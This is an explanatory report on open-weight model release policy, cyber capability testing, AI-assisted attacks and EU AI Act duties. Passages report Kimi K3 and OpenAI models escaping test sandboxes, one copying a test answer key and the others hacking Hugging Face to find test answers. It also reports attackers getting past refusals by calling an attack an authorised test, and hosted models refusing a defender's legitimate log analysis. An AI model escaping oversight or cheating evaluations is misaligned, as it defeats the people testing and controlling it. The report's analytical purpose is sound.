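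A developer that hosts its model can therefore judge the model and its safeguards together, but one that releases the weights has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. It has to ask what a competent attacker could do with the model after giving it some extra training.

OpenAI tried to answer that question before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the method, "malicious fine-tuning". OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, two areas where a model could be dangerous. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used practice exercises in a coding environment. They then compared this version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below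 its threshold. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 in both areas. In biology it was slightly ahead of existing open-weight models, but not by enough to advance the frontier much, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The researchers made two comparisons, one with a fixed level of danger and one with what anyone could already download. A developer that relies on the second can argue that releasing a dangerous model does little harm if a similar one is already public. By that reasoning, a threshold restrains only a developer about to release the most dangerous open model yet, and it loosens whenever someone else releases a model more dangerous than those already public.

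### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a service on 14 August 2026 and opened its API on 19 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost. The company said it would release the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying an open release.

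The company explained, and repeated in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. The improvement was partly deliberate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, the surprise was how much better the model also became at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks.

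Z.ai's own scores show the difference between finding flaws in code and exploiting them. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws and confirm that they are real, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can build attacks that use such flaws.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours (of 869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
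| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

(The model card labels the Claude results Fable 5. Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic offers to vetted organisations without its cyber safeguards.)

GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, but it effectively tied with Mythos 5, since it led by only about ten of 1,507 tasks on a single run. Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, was not far behind. The case for a delay rests on the other two benchmarks. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks, though it scored well below the closed models on both.

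All of these gains came from post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in June, so anyone with Z.ai's training methods and enough computers could in principle have turned it into something similar, though very few outsiders have either. Still, a safety test that measured only GLM-5.2's existing skills would have missed what Z.ai could get out of the same base two months later. That is a good reason to include further training in the test, as OpenAI did. Even then, testers can only use the training methods that exist at the time, while the weights remain available to people who later have better ones.

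During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It also described several protections, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it could enforce that only on its own service. It acknowledged in its launch post on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

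The company argued that it should publish anyway because defenders need the same tools. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. It said that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. A recent breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supported its argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because closed American models refused its requests for help.

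Z.ai announced the public download on 28 August, although some accounts date the files to 25 August. Cornelißen concluded in *GLM-5.3*, written the next day, that outsiders could not judge what Z.ai had achieved in the two weeks.

### What outside testers found afterwards

The first major assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. On 17 September, it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer gap.

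Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that the model could build complete attacks on its own and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques defeated its protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The paper concluded that the release had significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

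Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as reckless. It had also restricted Mythos, a choice that looks wiser if an open rival is dangerous. But other testers reached similar conclusions. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

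The testers disagreed much more about how close GLM-5.3 was to the closed frontier. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On ExploitBench, it was more than 20 points behind. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test for Irregular. A policy against publishing a model "as capable as Mythos" might therefore have blocked or allowed GLM-5.3's release, depending on which test the developer chose.

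Memory can also raise a model's score. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, because remembering the original made the planted flaws easier to spot. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models. CyberGym uses known flaws, so memory may have raised scores there too and may have made the models look better at finding new flaws than they are. Inflated scores at least lead a developer applying a threshold to be more cautious. A developer that tests too little, or trains the model badly for the test, will make the opposite mistake and release a model that is more dangerous than the developer realises.

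### Which policies would forbid publication

Meta wrote the clearest prohibition. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 rates a model "high" risk if it gives significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and Meta may not release such a model until it has reduced the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, Meta must stop developing it. The word "uniquely" creates a large exception, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could carry out with a rival's model. Meta updated its policy in April 2026 and later published Muse Spark Open, so it presumably judged the risk acceptable.

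OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys any model with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It has no separate rule against open weights, but because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, the requirement comes close to a ban on releasing the weights of High-capability models. OpenAI has treated its main closed models as High in biology since the summer of 2025, so it could hardly release the weights of similar models under its own rules. But the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues describe it, would seem to be such a system.

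Z.ai made a similar promise in 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to set risk thresholds and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They were supposed to publish their policies by February 2025, and Z.ai missed that deadline. When it delayed GLM-5.3, it announced test scores and a timetable, but apparently did not say what result would have made it keep the weights private.

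DeepSeek has gone further on paper, with a December 2026 policy that sets safety conditions for publishing its most capable weights, separate from the decision to open the online service. This lets DeepSeek withhold a model's weights on safety grounds and still earn money from the model, whereas a company that makes a single decision for both has to take the risks of open weights in order to sell anything.

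Moonshot instead dealt with the problem during training, by removing cyber-related material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its stated aim was not to extend the cyber frontier. Like OpenAI's second comparison, that standard is relative, so it would not stop Moonshot from matching a dangerous model that another company had already released.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote the most explicit Chinese framework in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. Its "red lines" mark risks that no developer should accept, and a developer that crosses one should suspend deployment or development. The laboratory can apply the framework to its own open models, but it has no authority over Z.ai or Moonshot.

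| Developer or institute | Condition that would stop publication | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025 framework) | "High" risk that Meta has not reduced | Meta |
| OpenAI | "High" capability without adequate safeguards | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | Failure to meet its conditions for the most capable weights | DeepSeek |
| Z.ai | General promise of 2024, no known threshold | Z.ai |
| Moonshot | Stated aim of not extending the cyber frontier | Moonshot |
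| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Crossing a red line | Whoever adopts the framework |

In every case, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has crossed the safety threshold. American developers face a little outside pressure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of it. That is a small sum for Meta or OpenAI, and they can usually avoid the penalty by rewriting the framework first. No equivalent law binds Chinese developers to their own thresholds, although a regulator that wanted to stop a release could cite the company's policy as a convenient reason.

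### A first step or a short pause

Safety delays so far support the view that releases will continue. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests and published it less than a month later. Z.ai announced its timetable for GLM-5.3 before finishing the assessment, which suggests it expected to pass. The later tests also make it doubtful that the two weeks removed much of the danger. The Batch called Z.ai's measures "temporary guardrails", in contrast to the permanent access limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

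Even a short delay can be useful, though, because it gives outsiders time to test a model while the developer can still change its mind. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests run between K3's launch in July and the planned release of its weights. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. That result gave Moonshot little reason to stop the release, but a worse one would have made it awkward to go ahead.

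Developers can also use the time to repair software. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 were public. Later open models cannot exploit the flaws that defenders fix. Two weeks is too short for most of that work, since maintainers have to write a fix and users then have to install it. Cyber ability is therefore a stronger reason to delay a release by several months than to withhold a model permanently.

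The developers' behaviour since August somewhat supports the view that GLM-5.3 was a first step. Z.ai took nine days to open the API for GLM-5.4, up from five for GLM-5.3, and set no deadline for the weights. DeepSeek has also adopted a new policy and Moonshot has changed its training data, so three of the four leading releasers have now let safety affect what they publish or when. The fourth, Alibaba, had already closed its flagship model.

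However, none of them has yet refused to publish a finished model on safety grounds, and the first to do so would put itself at a serious disadvantage. If Z.ai held back a model and Moonshot published a similar one a month later, Z.ai would have lost its users' attention without preventing anyone from getting the capability. It would then have a good argument for releasing its own model. A threshold can keep a whole class of models private only if every developer able to build them follows roughly the same limit, and so far each has written its own.

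A lasting refusal to release a model seems more likely over biology than over hacking. Society cannot protect people against a new pathogen the way it patches software, so delaying a release by a few months would do much less to make it safe. But a developer could still publish the model after filtering data on pathogens out of its training, as Moonshot did with data on hacking. Hacking data is difficult to remove without making a model worse at programming, which many customers pay for, but few customers would miss detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

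## The case that a serious misuse incident will force closure

No leading open-weight developer has withheld a finished model because of how people might misuse it. People who expect a misuse incident to force closure think this will change after the first disaster. For that to happen, someone has to cause serious harm, and investigators have to trace it to a particular open-weight model. The public and officials then have to blame the decision to publish it, and a government or developer has to stop further releases.

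By early December 2026, AI-assisted attacks were common, and some had done real damage. But in no well-documented case of serious harm was there good evidence that the attacker had run downloaded weights.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek

The best-documented case is that of a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who set up a DeepSeek model to attack computers autonomously. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the case in July 2026. The model ran inside Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model operate a computer, and received instructions over Telegram. It searched for exposed systems, chose flaws to try and downloaded attack code. While carrying out one instruction, it also exposed the hacker's entire home directory to the internet by mistake, which allowed Unit 42 to read the logs.

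The model's own attacks all failed, mostly because the targets required a login. The hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The targets were in three countries, including China and Malaysia, according to *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026).

The hacker reached the model through DeepSeek's own API, so keeping the weights private would not have prevented the campaign. DeepSeek could have blocked the account. OpenAI, whose tools the hacker also tried, told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign.

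In August the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported wider use of AI by experienced hackers. Groups linked to the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 had scripts and logs that showed the groups using DeepSeek throughout their operations, though it could not always identify the model. This is stronger evidence of harm than the Zhuhai case, but the attacks may have increased for other reasons, and the groups could have used DeepSeek's service instead of its weights. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, and it published another model's weights in October.

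TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. If that is right, withholding the largest models would do little to hinder hackers for now.

### The Kimi K3 escape

Another 2026 event is weaker evidence than it may seem. In August, the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment the firm had built with software from the UK AI Security Institute. Frontier had left the environment's internet connection open by mistake, and the model used it to copy the test's answer key from GitHub, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no direct harm.

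Nobody was misusing K3 when it cheated on a test. Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that American models that escaped from tests that summer also hacked outside organisations. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, still found K3 worrying because anyone can download it and it lacks guardrails against hacking.

### Why investigators often cannot name the model

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the provider can have a record of the account, the prompts and the answers. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was probably solved using such records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but the company did not know whether the agent ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one.

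Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) identified the source of the attack. The attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). They had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests. Until OpenAI came forward, anyone could have blamed the break-in on a Chinese open-weight model.

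If attackers run downloaded weights on their own machines, no outside company has a log of how they used the model. The victim sees only the commands that arrive, which many different models could have written. The attackers can also retrain the model or switch between several. To identify the model, investigators then need a leak, a seized computer or a mistake like the one in Zhuhai, so the cases they solve probably overrepresent careless attackers and hosted models. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products either. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) expects AI-built malware to also make it harder to link attacks to known groups.

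Investigators may be unable to identify the model used in an attack even when they have the attackers' own files. In early July 2026, AI agents spent four days inside Taiwanese government networks. They mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the Israeli security firm Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation. Lee notes that Dream still could not determine which model the attackers had used.

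Dream identified two open-source frameworks in the attack, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, whereas CyberScoop attributes it to "open-source artificial intelligence models". Both frameworks can also run closed models. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming a state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

The role of open weights in the autumn's big attacks is just as uncertain. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the theft of more than 50,000 keys and other credentials. The security firm CloudSEK found that the attacker used six AI tools, each for a different job, which makes it hard to blame any one model. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another campaign, in which partners of two ransomware groups targeted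 an estimated 62 organisations. They used commercial models hosted through OpenRouter, and when a model refused, they described the attack as an authorised security test.

One of those groups, The Gentlemen, had also looked at a more dangerous option, a version of Qwen altered to remove its refusals. A member shared it in leaked chats analysed by the security firm KELA. Only open weights make such an alteration possible, but sharing the file does not show that the group used it in an attack.

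### Whether people would blame publication

Governments sometimes act before any harm occurs, as with the June order against Anthropic, which followed reports of a jailbreak. But it is harder to blame an attack on the publication of a model when closed models help people do the same things. In 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against 30 organisations, and Anthropic kept selling it. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with mostly closed AI models, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* suggests that another ordinary ransomware case would hardly stand out.

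Officials mostly responded to the late 2026 attacks by strengthening their defences. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said on 30 November that it had dealt with "numerous" attacks that used AI hacking frameworks against government bodies and critical infrastructure. It named the frameworks, which included Artex and Cairn, and published advice on them (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

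Hackers apparently used AI tools to breach a Canadian system that issues export permits, including for nuclear reactors (The Irish Times, *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026). The government warned that it might take some public services offline (ABC News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*, 2026). This fits the argument in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security) that attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defence.

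### The dispute over defenders and attackers

Supporters of open weights can also point to an incident in which an open model helped the victim. After the July break-in, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

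Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told Fortune that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". He argues that attackers already ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks this overstates the benefit to defenders. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because it didn't refuse to handle attack code, but for the same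 reason it would also help someone attacking a hospital.

Delangue and Papadatos have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own computers, and can fix its systems in days. A hospital usually has to wait for a supplier to repair its software, then for a safe time to install the update. An open model may help the supplier find the flaw sooner, but it does not shorten the hospital's wait. Papadatos's argument is therefore stronger for the months just after a powerful model comes out, and for organisations that are slow to update.

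The Hugging Face case also gives only limited support for publishing future models. GLM-5.2 was already public, so defenders would have kept it even if Z.ai had then stopped releasing new weights. Providers of closed models could also approve security teams in advance and relax filters for them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

In Washington, though, the case helped the supporters of open weights. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, cited it as evidence that guardrails had hindered defence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

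### Harm in China and harm elsewhere

An attack inside China is more likely to stop Chinese releases than one elsewhere, because only Beijing can order the leading releasers to close. The Zhuhai hacker came closer to such an attack than the results suggest. The DeepSeek model targeted Chinese systems. It found 25,209 exposed copies of one program in China, sampled about 100 and identified three vulnerable versions. Unit 42 judged that targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack.

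Beijing has announced no restriction in response to that case. But *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reports that the October draft's ban on exporting AI that generates malware cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Attacks on Taiwan by groups that work for the Chinese state, however, give Beijing little reason to restrict the models those groups use.

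Western governments cannot stop Moonshot from uploading weights in China, but after an attack at home they could ban companies from hosting or using its models, or cut it off from American suppliers. In 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to supply them.

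American developers would be much easier to stop. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly did not cover open-source ones in the summer of 2026, and a disaster would press officials to include them. They could send Meta a letter before it published its next model, as they sent Anthropic one about its closed models in June. An attack with a Chinese model could therefore end American open releases while Chinese ones continued.

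### What kind of incident would be enough

No government has yet ended open releases because of an attack, so any answer is a judgement. Data theft on the scale seen in 2026 is probably not enough, even with a confirmed link to an open-weight model. Beijing would plausibly act if its investigators believed that a recent Chinese model had carried out most of an attack that shut down payments, electricity or hospitals in a large Chinese city for several days, or that exposed military secrets. It would not have to prove the model's role in public, so weak attribution would be less of an obstacle.

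In the United States or Europe, similar disruption or a few deaths would probably lead to bans on hosting and use if the evidence against the model were strong. Stopping Chinese uploads as well would probably take a much larger disaster, with enough deaths that Beijing saw the releases as a diplomatic liability.

A developer might react to a less serious incident. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a lawsuit or a threat of sanctions could convince it to delay a model. But it has already taken the less drastic step of removing hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would probably do more of that before it stopped publishing its models.

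Of all kinds of misuse, a biological attack would be the most likely to change minds in both Beijing and Washington. It could also be the hardest to trace to a model, because a pathogen carries no sign of which model helped someone make it. Investigators would need to find the maker's computer.

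## The case that European rules will lead developers to withhold weights from Europe

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, already places duties on any company that makes a large model available there, including an open-weight model. These duties apply whether or not anyone has misused the model, and a developer can try to avoid them by excluding Europe from its licence. Meta and Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, have both excluded Europe from some licences. But the Act is a poor explanation for their choices, and Tencent dropped the exclusion for its main language model in July 2026.

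### What the Act requires of developers

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, covering the model's design, training data, computing and energy use
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
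- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if the developer has no base there.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model "without monetisation". DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 and Alibaba's for Qwen3.8-Max probably don't, because they require large hosts to sign separate agreements.

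A developer loses the exemption if its model carries "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in China's October draft. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, a duty that makes little sense once anyone can download the model.

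The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from the number, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold but as capable as the most advanced ones.

### Which open models cross the threshold

The leading open models of late 2025 and January 2026 were below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold, but Epoch marks that figure as speculative, and Alibaba sold the model only as a service.

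The flagships of late 2026 are much larger. Their training compute can be roughly estimated with a rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so Epoch's estimate implies that Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens. The table uses the same token count for newer models, including the preview version of Tencent's Hy4, for which Tencent (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters.

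| Model | Active parameters | Operations at 30 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 16 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 18 trillion |
| Hy4 preview | 49 billion | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 34 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 40 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 16 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 104 trillion |

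Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max almost certainly exceed the threshold, since Moonshot and Alibaba would have had to train them on far less text than was used for K2.5 to stay below it. Hy4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open are too close to the threshold to tell. The Act counts all the computing used to develop a model, so heavy post-training could put either of them above it. DeepSeek's cheap model is well below.

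Moonshot would also struggle to argue that K3.1 Pro is less capable than its size suggests, because the model ranked second in the world at launch. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could face the stricter duties even if its training stayed below the threshold, because the Commission could designate it for its hacking ability.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 or later, but the National Law Review noted that the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The amendments therefore gave open-weight developers no relief from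 those duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market wherever the developer is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

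The largest possible fine for a start-up with turnover below €500 million is €15 million. 第一财经 converts this to about 120 million yuan, which is more than a third of Z.ai's 2024 revenue. Z.ai has grown since then and could afford the fine, but the fine might exceed what it earns from European customers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who founded a firm that represents such companies.

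Some of the answers could be awkward for Chinese developers. The technical documentation has to cover the computing used to develop a model, and the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and it is unclear whether the AI Office counts as such a body.

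On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A recall would work much better on OpenAI's hosted models than on weights that people have already downloaded.

The Commission also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise these models. A small unit will probably look first at the companies with the most European users, which are mostly American developers of closed models.

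### How excluding Europe shifts the duties

The Commission counts a download as placing a model on the EU market, so a developer in Beijing takes on the Act's duties when it uploads weights that Europeans can use. But the developer can pass those duties on, and may save itself a lot of work, if its licence clearly rules out use in the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that brings the model into Europe anyway then becomes the provider, which is the party responsible for complying.

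Excluding Europe from a model's licence only helps if the developer also stops selling access to the model there, because selling access through an API or an app also places the model on the market. Moonshot could exclude Europe from the Kimi K3 licence, but it would still have the same duties for K3 unless it stopped selling its own service to Europeans. In most cases, then, the Act gives a developer a reason to comply or to leave Europe altogether, but little reason to withhold only the weights.

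The duty to reduce systemic risks may be an exception. A developer can show regulators the filters on its hosted service, but it has little comparable to show for downloaded weights. If the AI Office accepted a model as a hosted service but objected to releasing its weights, the developer would have a legal reason to keep selling access in Europe while withholding the weights. GLM-5.3 would have been a plausible candidate for such an objection, given how easily testers got around its protections.

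### What European users lose

The *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0 Community License Agreement* from September 2025, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, grants rights everywhere except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under its terms, any use outside the permitted territory is "unlicensed and unauthorized". The ban also covers the model's outputs, so a French advertising agency could not use a picture that someone in Canada had made with it.

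None of this stops a hobbyist in Europe from getting the file, and Tencent is unlikely to sue over a few pictures, but the uncertainty deters some people. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for people who run image and video models, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could publish videos made with Tencent's model or should avoid it completely.

Companies have more to lose. A bank that used an excluded model would break the licence, and if it released the model in a product of its own, it could also become responsible for duties under the Act. To meet them, it would need details of the training data that only the developer has. Hosts are restricted too, because Tencent's licence allows them to offer the model only within the permitted territory. A cloud company in Virginia would have to refuse European customers even if the weights never left the United States.

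Meta's exclusions were narrower. The terms for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, which handle images as well as text, gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Meta used the same wording for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it applied to every Llama 4 model because all of them were multimodal. But the terms exempted end users of finished products, so a German could use an American app built on Llama 4 even though a German start-up could not legally build the same app.

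### Why Meta excluded Europe

The AI Act's threshold for stricter duties does not explain which models Meta withheld from Europe. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and let Europeans use it. Two months later it withheld the image models in Llama 3.2 from them, though the smaller one had only 11 billion parameters. If Meta had wanted to avoid the stricter duties, it would have withheld the larger text model first.

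Data protection fits the pattern better. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to. The following month Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was with training on European users' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not with the AI Act.

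Regulation still caused the withholding in this case, but easing the AI Act would not have prevented it. The GDPR may become less of an obstacle. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Commission has proposed separate changes to the GDPR, which the European Parliament and member states are still negotiating.

Meta was also trying to influence the rules. Less than a week before it launched Llama 3.2, Meta and other companies published an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal models. They complained about data protection authorities in particular. Withholding a model made that warning more credible. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as PPC Land reported. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply in other ways. Meta's caution was probably part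 legal and part bargaining, but it's hard to tell from outside how much was each.

### Tencent's reversal

Tencent began excluding Europe well before the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. Its licences for a video model in December 2024 and a 3D model in January 2025 both contained the exclusion, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *Tencent Hunyuan 3D 2.0 Community License Agreement*. Tencent may have been preparing for the Act, which was already law, but that would not explain why it also excluded the United Kingdom, which has no comparable AI law. All three excluded territories have strict data protection laws, which may have worried Tencent more. The company does not seem to have explained the exclusions publicly.

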